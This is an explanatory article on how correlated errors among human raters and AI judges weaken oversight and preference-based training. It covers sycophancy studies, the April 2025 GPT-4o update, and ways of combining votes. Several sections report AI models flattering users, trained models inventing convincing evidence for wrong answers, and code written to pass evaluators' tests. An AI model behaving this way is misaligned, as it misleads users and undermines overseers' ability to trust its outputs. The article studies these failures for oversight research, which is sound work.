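Kohli also gives figures for people: 5.8 effective judges on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. These are roughly twice the figures for the models. Panel size explains very little of this advantage, although the human panels had ten members and the AI panel had nine. Under the formula, the human figures imply error correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, and nine people with those correlations would count as 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 effective judges.

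The answer key is a bigger problem. The correct label is whatever most of the 100 people chose, so a person is in error only by disagreeing with the majority. If a misleading sentence fools 80 of them, their answer is marked correct and the 20 who saw through it are marked wrong. A bias that all people share therefore can't show up as an error. On a question with two options, at most half the people can be in error, so the data can't contain a question that most people get wrong, and an unlimited panel of people would score 100 percent by definition.

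Kohli also simulated the panels of ten by drawing ten labels for each item from the pooled answers, which treats the people as interchangeable. If some of them share a habit, for instance because they had the same training, pooling hides it.

The same key distorts the figures for the AI judges in both directions. A judge that has picked up a human error gets credit for it, so the correlation of 0.39 leaves out the shared errors that came from people. A judge that is right where most people are wrong is marked as mistaken. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 22 are doubtful because no label had the support of half the people. But doubtful items can't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 independent judges.

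A fairer test of people scores them against an answer key written by someone else. Google DeepMind's *Human AI complementarity* provides a rough version of this test. In it, 475 online workers checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models, and researchers compared their ratings with labels from more careful raters. Individual workers were right 75.1 percent of the time, and the majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6 percent of the time. If five raters with the same individual accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 90 percent of the time. So people's errors are also far from independent when someone else writes the key, although differences in difficulty between sentences must explain part of the shortfall. This comparison can't detect mistakes that the careful raters shared with the workers.

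### Shared mistakes across hundreds of models

Nine models are a small sample, but larger studies have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models in one public collection and 349 in another. It measured how often two models give the same answer to a question that both get wrong. In the smaller collection, the average was 60 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. In the larger collection, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice.

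When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although the two have no publicly known connection.

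Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models agree whenever they are right. Two unrelated models with 90 percent accuracy would both be right on 81 percent of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, and define

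similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

On this measure of similarity, 0 means two models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. The calculation uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose differently. Across 130 models, more accurate models were more similar to equally capable models from other developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. Goel and colleagues warn that, if the trend continues, it could undermine the independence that juries of AI judges rely on.

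Errors in the answer keys may exaggerate how steeply error correlation rises with ability. Suppose that three questions in a hundred have the wrong answer marked as correct. Two models that knew everything would both be marked wrong on those three questions, and would give the same answer to each. Most of a weak model's recorded errors are real mistakes, but as models improve, errors in the key make up a larger share. These errors could hardly account for the high agreement among mediocre models.

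Similarity also affects a judge's verdicts. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate by ten percentage points.

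Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen. A judge accepts an answer that matches its own, so it gives credit for every error it shares with the model and withholds credit for correct answers it doesn't know. Suppose the judge and the model are both wrong on 20 of 100 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, the judge rewards 12 false answers, compared with about seven if they agreed only at a chance rate of one third. In training, the model would learn the judge's misconceptions.

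Differences between models can be useful in training too. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where the two models' errors were less similar. They caution that all these results are correlations. Establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. They also had to measure similarity on multiple-choice questions, whereas an AI judge usually reads open-ended text during training.

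### One assistant for every overseer

Overseers who start out independent can lose that independence when they share a tool. Suppose eleven reviewers each pick the correct explanation 70 percent of the time, independently, so their majority is right 92 percent of the time. The software company then gives them all the same AI assistant, which is right 88 percent of the time. Each reviewer follows its advice on a random 60 percent of pairs and decides alone on the rest.

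With the assistant, each reviewer's accuracy rises from 70 to 81 percent, but the majority's accuracy falls from 92 to 89 percent. A company that tested its reviewers one at a time would see only the improvement. When the assistant is wrong, each reviewer is right only 28 percent of the time, so the majority almost always follows the assistant. The reviewers' errors have a correlation of about 0.25, which makes the eleven reviewers about as informative as three independent ones. Even an unlimited panel would be wrong whenever the assistant was, whereas an unlimited panel without the assistant would never be wrong.

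The result depends on the reviewers being independent to begin with. If a fifth of the pairs are traps, as in the earlier example, the majority of eleven reviewers is right only 75 percent of the time without help. An assistant whose errors are unrelated to the traps would raise that to 87 percent. A shared assistant can therefore replace a worse shared error with a milder one, provided it isn't prone to the same errors as the reviewers. AI judges tend to share mistakes with other models, so a developer can't assume this condition holds when the assistant is helping people check another AI system.

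How much people follow a wrong assistant has to be measured on the cases where it is wrong. Bridgers (2024) explains in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the Google DeepMind research, that assistance may raise average accuracy while making raters less accurate on those cases than they would be alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out the company's safety plans, warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved.

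The experiments in *Human AI complementarity* support this. An AI assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed each group of raters different parts of this output, focusing on 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. When the verdict was right, raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 86 percent of the time, the best result of any group. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. Warnings that the assistant could be mistaken did not prevent this.

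Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were more accurate overall. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, their accuracy was 79.3 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for unaided raters. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, individual raters with this kind of help were right 75.1 percent of the time on the 280 sentences, and their majority vote was right 84.5 percent of the time. Voting added 9.4 percentage points even though everyone had read the same evidence, apparently because raters who have to reach their own conclusions still differ enough in their judgments.

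People and AI can also divide the cases between them. The researchers had the AI rate each sentence many times and used the share of ratings that agreed as its confidence. They accepted the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62 percent and gave the remaining 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, and the majority of unaided people was right 71.3 percent of the time. Across all sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7 percent of the time. Combining it with unaided people raised this to 89.3 percent, and combining it with people who had the evidence raised it to 91.3 percent.

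This arrangement does not correct the AI's confident mistakes. The published figures imply that about 125 of the roughly 167 errors remaining in the best version were on sentences that the rule for dividing the cases never sent to a person, so better raters could not have caught them.

Assistance also helped less as the raters gained experience. In a later round, the accuracy of unaided individuals from the same pool had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing them the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than unaided raters.

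## Shared bias in preference data and deployed AI systems

Chatbot developers collect far more judgements than any of these panels produced, usually without an answer key. At that scale, a consistent mistake in the ratings is probably one that many people make. The best-studied candidate is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them instead of giving accurate answers or good advice.

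*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) documented sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. When users questioned an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

### Which answers raters prefer

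To find out whether human ratings encourage this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's own views. A logistic regression then predicted people's choices from these features:

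P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁f₁ + … + w₂₃f₂₃))).

Each f is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal, and each w is the weight that raters appear to give the feature. The regression was right on 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the largest effects, although an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so the raters wanted true answers, but they seem to have given some extra credit for agreement.

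A regression can't rule out that agreement correlates with some quality missing from the list, so Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. Five crowd-workers without internet access judged each pair of answers, choosing between a correction with an explanation and a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers had not voiced the misconceptions themselves, so the false answers were not flattering them. Those who chose a false answer were probably convinced by its arguments.

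Sharma and colleagues mention pooling more people's preferences as one possible remedy. A majority vote would help only with misconceptions that fool fewer than half the raters. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction close to half the time (45 percent).

### How training enlarges a small preference

A six-point advantage may sound harmless. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with it. In their idealised version of RLHF, the trained model gives an answer with a probability proportional to

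(probability before training) × exp(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high reward.

Suppose the answers to some question differ only in whether they agree with the user, and raters choose the agreeing answer 56 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answer gets ln(56/44), or about 0.24, more reward. If the model agreed 10 percent of the time before training and β is 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 11, and the model agrees 55 percent of the time afterward. More ratings would not shrink the gap of 0.24, and majority votes would widen it. If 101 independent raters voted on each pair, the agreeing answer would win 89 percent of the time, and the gap would be about 2.1.

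Real answers also differ in accuracy, which raters reward too. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak optimisation, sycophancy grows if answers that agree with the user receive more reward on average than answers that correct them. Under strong optimisation, the highest rewards matter most, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can be enough to increase sycophancy. If a model almost never agrees with false statements before this training, there is little sycophancy for the training to amplify.

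They tested this on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Keeping the highest-scoring of several generated answers made the output more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. This may be why Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against Claude 2's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

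Human preferences are probably not the only source of sycophancy, though. Sharma and colleagues saw it in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 13 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to continue text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did so. That training starts with imitating example answers, so the habit need not come from preference ratings. A second form of sycophancy in the same models had a different origin.

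### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting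 sycophancy.

ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time disagreed about almost everything, but their feedback could still push the model in one direction. Suppose half of them tell ChatGPT that a film is brilliant, half say it is dreadful, and everyone gives a thumbs-up to replies that agree. Praise and criticism of the film earn equally many thumbs-ups, so the opinions cancel out. But training compares each reply with the message it answers, and every thumbs-up rewarded agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) observes that sycophancy is a relation between the prompt and the response. Shapira and colleagues make the same point formally, showing that ratings can favour the user's side on prompts that take opposite sides of one issue.

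ChatGPT users also rate replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophancy than having strangers rate the replies, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to give low ratings to replies that correct it. If so, the thumbs buttons are a worse source of feedback in this respect than hired raters, even if many more people use them.

Several checks failed to stop the release. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. People also liked the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the update stood out among several candidates because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back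 daily. The A/B test could hardly have caught the sycophancy, since it measured success by the same kind of approval that had entered the reward.

The only warning came from a small group. Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone discussed its sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI relied on its quantitative results and launched the model anyway. Many vocal users then complained at once. They may not have been typical, but the same person could also enjoy one flattering reply and dislike a chatbot that always flatters, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback.

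OpenAI first changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, then restored an earlier version of the model. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and adjust its training to reduce sycophancy. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B test results looked good. These changes to the release process would help the company notice a biased model, but they would not remove the bias from users' feedback.

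The size of the thumbs signal's contribution is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, in which each change "may have played a part" and user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It published no experiment retraining the model without the new signal. It is also unclear how new the signal was, since the first account describes thumbs feedback as something OpenAI already used. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to putting too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. But they also report that the restored version, from late March, was one of those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic, and a reward signal introduced in April can't have caused that version's sycophancy.

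### A controlled experiment on misleading answers

A laboratory can compare the same model before and after training on tasks with known correct answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this for two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each task without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after training.

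Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against one of two reward models. The first was built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the second from preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after observing that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

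| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of these settings. After training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

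Error rates rose for 71 and 76 percent of the readers in the two reading settings, and for 90 percent of the programmers, so the model seems to have learned to exploit weaknesses that most evaluators shared. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correctness, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the code cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88 percent of cases the remaining text contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it couldn't recognise a right answer. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer either, so sounding persuasive was almost the only way to earn reward. When they reran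 the original set-up, the model gave the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and gave both the model and its judge the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to read long texts. That is a fair description of many evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model should also lack the full story.

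The human results still show that people approve more wrong answers from a model trained this way, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. If the model can find the right answer and the judge can partly check it, being right may be the easier way to earn reward. However, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 28 percent of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

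### Length, formatting and confidence

Raters also respond to an answer's style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train popular reward models. When only one of two answers used list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent when only one contained jargon.

Formatted answers may also be better in other ways, so Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, more technical, more sycophantic or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The automated judges chose the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time and the longer one 60.1 percent of the time. People liked structure too, but across all five features their choices correlated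 slightly negatively with the exaggerated feature (−0.12), while a strong reward model's choices correlated positively with it (+0.36).

A reward model can learn a bias that its raters don't have. If thorough answers tend to be long, raters who prefer thoroughness will mostly choose long answers, and the model may learn to reward length instead. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this, because longer answers would still tend to be more thorough. Comparing answers that differ only in length could correct it.

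The same experiment offers some evidence against the claim that human raters favor sycophancy. People chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, while the large language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time. The flattery may have been too obvious, with phrases such as "your insightful question", or people may be less susceptible to flattery meant for someone else, as Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about users rating their own conversations would suggest.

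*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with the answers' scores on safety-critical criteria. The preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, but preference was negatively associated with the safety scores. Sharma and colleagues' regression is suggestive evidence of a bias toward confidence. Authoritative answers, defined as those written in a confident or forceful way that may leave out nuance, were more likely to be preferred even with truthfulness and the other features held equal.

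### Separating a shared bias from a shared value

People who choose a list 65.5 percent of the time may be overrating it because it looks organised, or they may find it easier to read and be right to prefer it. Both explanations predict the same choices, so a developer who wants to subtract the effect of formatting statistically must first decide how much of that effect readers would want to keep.

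Factual answers, such as those about the misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' study, can be checked against a correct answer, but personal advice is harder to judge. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the posters they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases. In two experiments, 1,604 participants read or received advice about a conflict from either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. They rated the sycophantic advice about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted that model more. The sycophantic advice also made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

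Cheng and colleagues interpret this as people preferring advice that harms their judgement. That seems plausible, but it depends on whether the participants were in the wrong, because a supportive answer would have served someone well if they were right to stand firm. In the first experiment, participants considered cases that Reddit had already judged. Those verdicts were majority votes and probably reflect American norms, as the researchers note of their human comparisons. In the second, participants discussed conflicts from their own lives, and no outsider had heard the other side.

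Calling an answer sycophantic involves a similar judgement. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy and argue that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related concepts. They also criticise the field for not studying how people perceive the answers. Asking people would at least show whether users who reward agreement still endorse that preference once they know about it, which a thumbs-up cannot show.

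The effect of human feedback is also hard to measure in deployed systems, because no version of ChatGPT went through the same training without it. OpenAI's A/B test assigned users to different versions, but the versions differed in several ways at once, and the test measured what users liked. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, the company would have had to train two models that differed only in that signal and compare them on questions where agreeing with the user was known to be wrong.

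## Ways of combining judgements that use more than the votes

Votes alone rarely reveal a mistake that everyone shares, so researchers have tried adding other information, such as how people expect others to vote, the correct answers to some questions, or which raters usually disagree with each other. Each method corrects some errors that a majority vote would leave, but still misses some kinds of shared bias.

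### Estimating how reliable each rater is

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way of working out patients' true answers from conflicting records, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. They had no answer key, so their method estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates together. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label video clips, describes the procedure in steps like these:

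1. Guess the right answer to each question from the votes.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out each rater's error rates.
3. Guess the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

On a question with two options, step 3 gives a rater with estimated accuracy p a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). One vote from a rater who is right 90 percent of the time outweighs five votes from raters who are right 60 percent of the time. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other option.

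The Dawid-Skene method estimates each rater's error rates separately for each correct answer, so it can correct for someone who says "no" too readily, even when most raters lean the same way. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, who missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three votes per item, Dawid-Skene labelled 88.1 percent of items correctly, compared with 79.4 percent for majority vote.

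However, the method assumes that raters' errors are independent once we know the right answer, and traps break this assumption. Suppose ten of the software company's eleven reviewers judge as before. They are right on 70 percent of ordinary pairs and 30 percent of traps, or 62 percent overall. The eleventh ignores length and is right on 70 percent of both kinds. Given enough pairs, the Dawid-Skene method will reverse these overall accuracies, estimating 70 percent for each of the ten and 62 percent for the eleventh.

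This happens because the method finds the explanation that looks better instead of the correct one, and the two differ on traps. Each of the ten picks the better-looking explanation 70 percent of the time on every kind of pair, independently of the others. The eleventh picks it 70 percent of the time on ordinary pairs but only 30 percent on traps, an average of 62 percent. If we mistake "looks better" for "is correct", the votes fit the assumption of independence perfectly, and the eleventh reviewer's good judgement on traps counts as error. More pairs would only make the wrong estimates more precise. No other method could do better from these votes alone, because ten good reviewers and one weaker one would produce the same votes if there were no traps.

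*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves a related result. Even if every judge does better than chance, a method that assumes independence can keep making errors at a constant rate however many judges vote, because it treats agreement among judges who are wrong together as strong evidence. An ideal method that knows how the votes depend on one another would make almost no errors on a large panel. In one of the paper's examples, each judge votes "yes" half the time whatever the right answer is, but the judges mostly vote together when it is "yes" and split more evenly when it is "no". The size of the majority therefore indicates the right answer, even though which side wins does not. The paper's method, which estimates such patterns, beat the standard ones on three real datasets. It still can't help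 the software company, whose votes contain no such pattern.

Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method on panels of AI judges. On the main task it was 70.7 percent accurate, slightly worse than a plain majority vote.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict, which it calls the surprisingly popular answer. In one experiment, people answered whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predicted how others would answer. Most said yes, probably because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore higher than the share of people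 who said it, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

To see why this might work, suppose 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 percent would say yes if it were not. People know both figures but aren't sure which situation they are in, so they predict that between 60 and 90 percent will say yes. If Philadelphia is not the capital, only 60 percent say yes, which is below the average prediction. "Yes" wins the vote in both situations, but it exceeds the average prediction, and so is surprisingly popular, only if Philadelphia is the capital.

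Weighting votes by confidence would not achieve the same thing. People on both sides of the Philadelphia question were about equally confident, and Prelec and colleagues show that this weighting can fail even when everyone reasons perfectly. They construct a case in which ideal reasoners vote the same way, with the same confidence, on the Philadelphia question and on whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, although the right answer is no to the first and yes to the second.

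| In the idealised model | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two questions. The predictions differ because people start with different background knowledge about how likely each answer is and how others would vote.

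Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 questions where they also asked about confidence, it made 35.8 percent fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2 percent fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. The gain was largest on state capitals, at 48 percent. It was only 14 percent on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that others would split about evenly.

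The artworks come closest to the problem of shared bias in oversight. When a work was worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly judging that it cost more than $30,000, but a majority vote was right only 10 percent of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and the majority vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule removed the bias, in effect by lowering the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50 to about 25 percent.

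This method works only if some people know better than the majority and also foresee its mistake. Suppose 70 percent of reviewers prefer the long explanation of the crash and predict that 90 percent of reviewers will do so. If the other 30 percent recognise the mistake and predict that 80 percent will make it, the average prediction is 87 percent. The long explanation gets only 70 percent, so the short one wins. If the 30 percent instead find the short explanation obviously better and predict that only 20 percent will choose the long one, the average prediction is 69 percent, and the long explanation wins by one point. If everyone prefers the long explanation, the short one can't win, because it gets no votes and so can't exceed its predicted share.

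A reviewer could also manipulate the result by lying about their prediction. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with payments that reward honest answers. Researchers have considered a related method, peer prediction, as a source of rewards for training AI. With language models, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found the surprisingly popular rule no better than a majority vote.

### Weights learned from known answers

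A company that knows the right answers to some of its questions can test its reviewers directly. A few hundred checked pairs would probably be enough to show that the eleventh reviewer is better than the other ten.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making*, tried this with news headlines comparing people by gender, ethnicity or age. They swapped the two groups in half of the headlines, so a headline about men being more likely than women to feel better off became one about women being more likely than men. They therefore knew which headlines were real without needing expert judgement. They had 200 people rate 48 headlines each, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" to be real, and used the ratings to simulate groups of different sizes. After each decision, the method for combining the ratings received the right answer and could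 adjust how much weight it gave each person.

A simple average preserved the participants' biases. People were too ready to believe headlines about age, for example, and more sceptical of those about ethnicity. The most successful method, ExpertiseTree, could learn different weights for headlines about gender, ethnicity and age. Each of the 120 headlines had a real and an altered version. People's average response was right about both versions of 52 headlines and wrong about both versions of 19. ExpertiseTree was right about both versions of 97 and wrong about both versions of 4. In groups of 36 people, it began to outperform the best individual after 24 headlines.

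Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, then gave the headlines to 18 AI models from seven companies. The models were individually more accurate than the average person, but their errors were much more alike. Nearly all of them rated genuine good news about White people as more believable than genuine good news about African Americans. The table shows the results for panels of eight. Bias is the difference between the likelihoods, from 0 to 1, that a panel gave to these two kinds of headline.

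| Panel | Accuracy, simple average | Bias | Accuracy, weights by category | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 65.2% | 0.24 | 70.1% | 0.14 |
| People | 61.1% | 0.17 | 74.9% | 0.08 |
| People and AI models | 64.1% | 0.21 | 77.7% | 0.05 |
| People and the strongest AI models | 67.8% | 0.23 | 81.3% | 0.04 |

Abels and Lenaerts conclude that averaging AI models can make bias worse. Their example is altered headlines about gender, where only a minority of the individual models had a statistically significant bias but their average did. However, the bias did not grow, since both the average panel and the average of the 18 individual models favoured women by 0.11. Averaging removed the noise that had hidden the bias, which would also make the bias easier for a reward model to learn.

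Learning from known answers reduced the bias in every kind of panel, but least in panels of only AI models. Using separate weights for each category didn't help those panels, which did just as well with one fixed set of weights (70.3 percent). For people, separate weights raised accuracy from 67.1 to 74.9 percent. Weights can shift influence towards members who are less biased on a given topic, but the AI models differed too little for this to help much. If every member had the same bias, no set of weights adding up to one could reduce it.

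The method also needs categories that people can identify before anyone knows the right answer. We can tell that a headline is about ethnicity by reading it, but the software company can't put traps in a separate category without first finding out which explanation is wrong. A developer with no answer key for the hardest questions would have to learn the weights on easier ones and hope that the same people are reliable on both.

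### Bridging between people who disagree

Most disputed posts on social media have no answer key either. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), instead uses disagreement between its users. Users write notes that correct a post or add context, and others rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note publicly if enough people "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Researchers call this bridging, and Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule for Meta's apps.

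Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the original algorithm, which predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note).

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(rater) is how lenient a particular rater is. The two f terms are the positions of the rater and the note on a line that the algorithm infers only from who rates notes alike, and this line resembles the political spectrum. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i(note), is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency can't explain. Under the original rule, a note needed an i(note) of at least 0.40 to appear publicly. The fitting procedure also penalises large i terms five times as heavily as large f terms, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoints where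 possible.

Suppose 90 raters are on the left, at position 1, and 10 are on the right, at −1. Everyone on the left and no one on the right finds the first note helpful, while 80% of each side find the second note helpful. The first note gets 90 helpful votes and the second gets 80. If we ignore the penalties and set μ and the raters' leniency to zero, the first note has an i(note) of 0.5 and a position of 0.5, while the second has an i(note) of 0.8 and a position of 0. Bridging discounts the bias that divides the raters, so it ranks the second note higher.

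Bridging seems to have worked in practice. An earlier version of the system published notes that at least 84 percent of raters found helpful. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw notes chosen that way were 22 percent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by bridging algorithms, the reduction was 41 percent.

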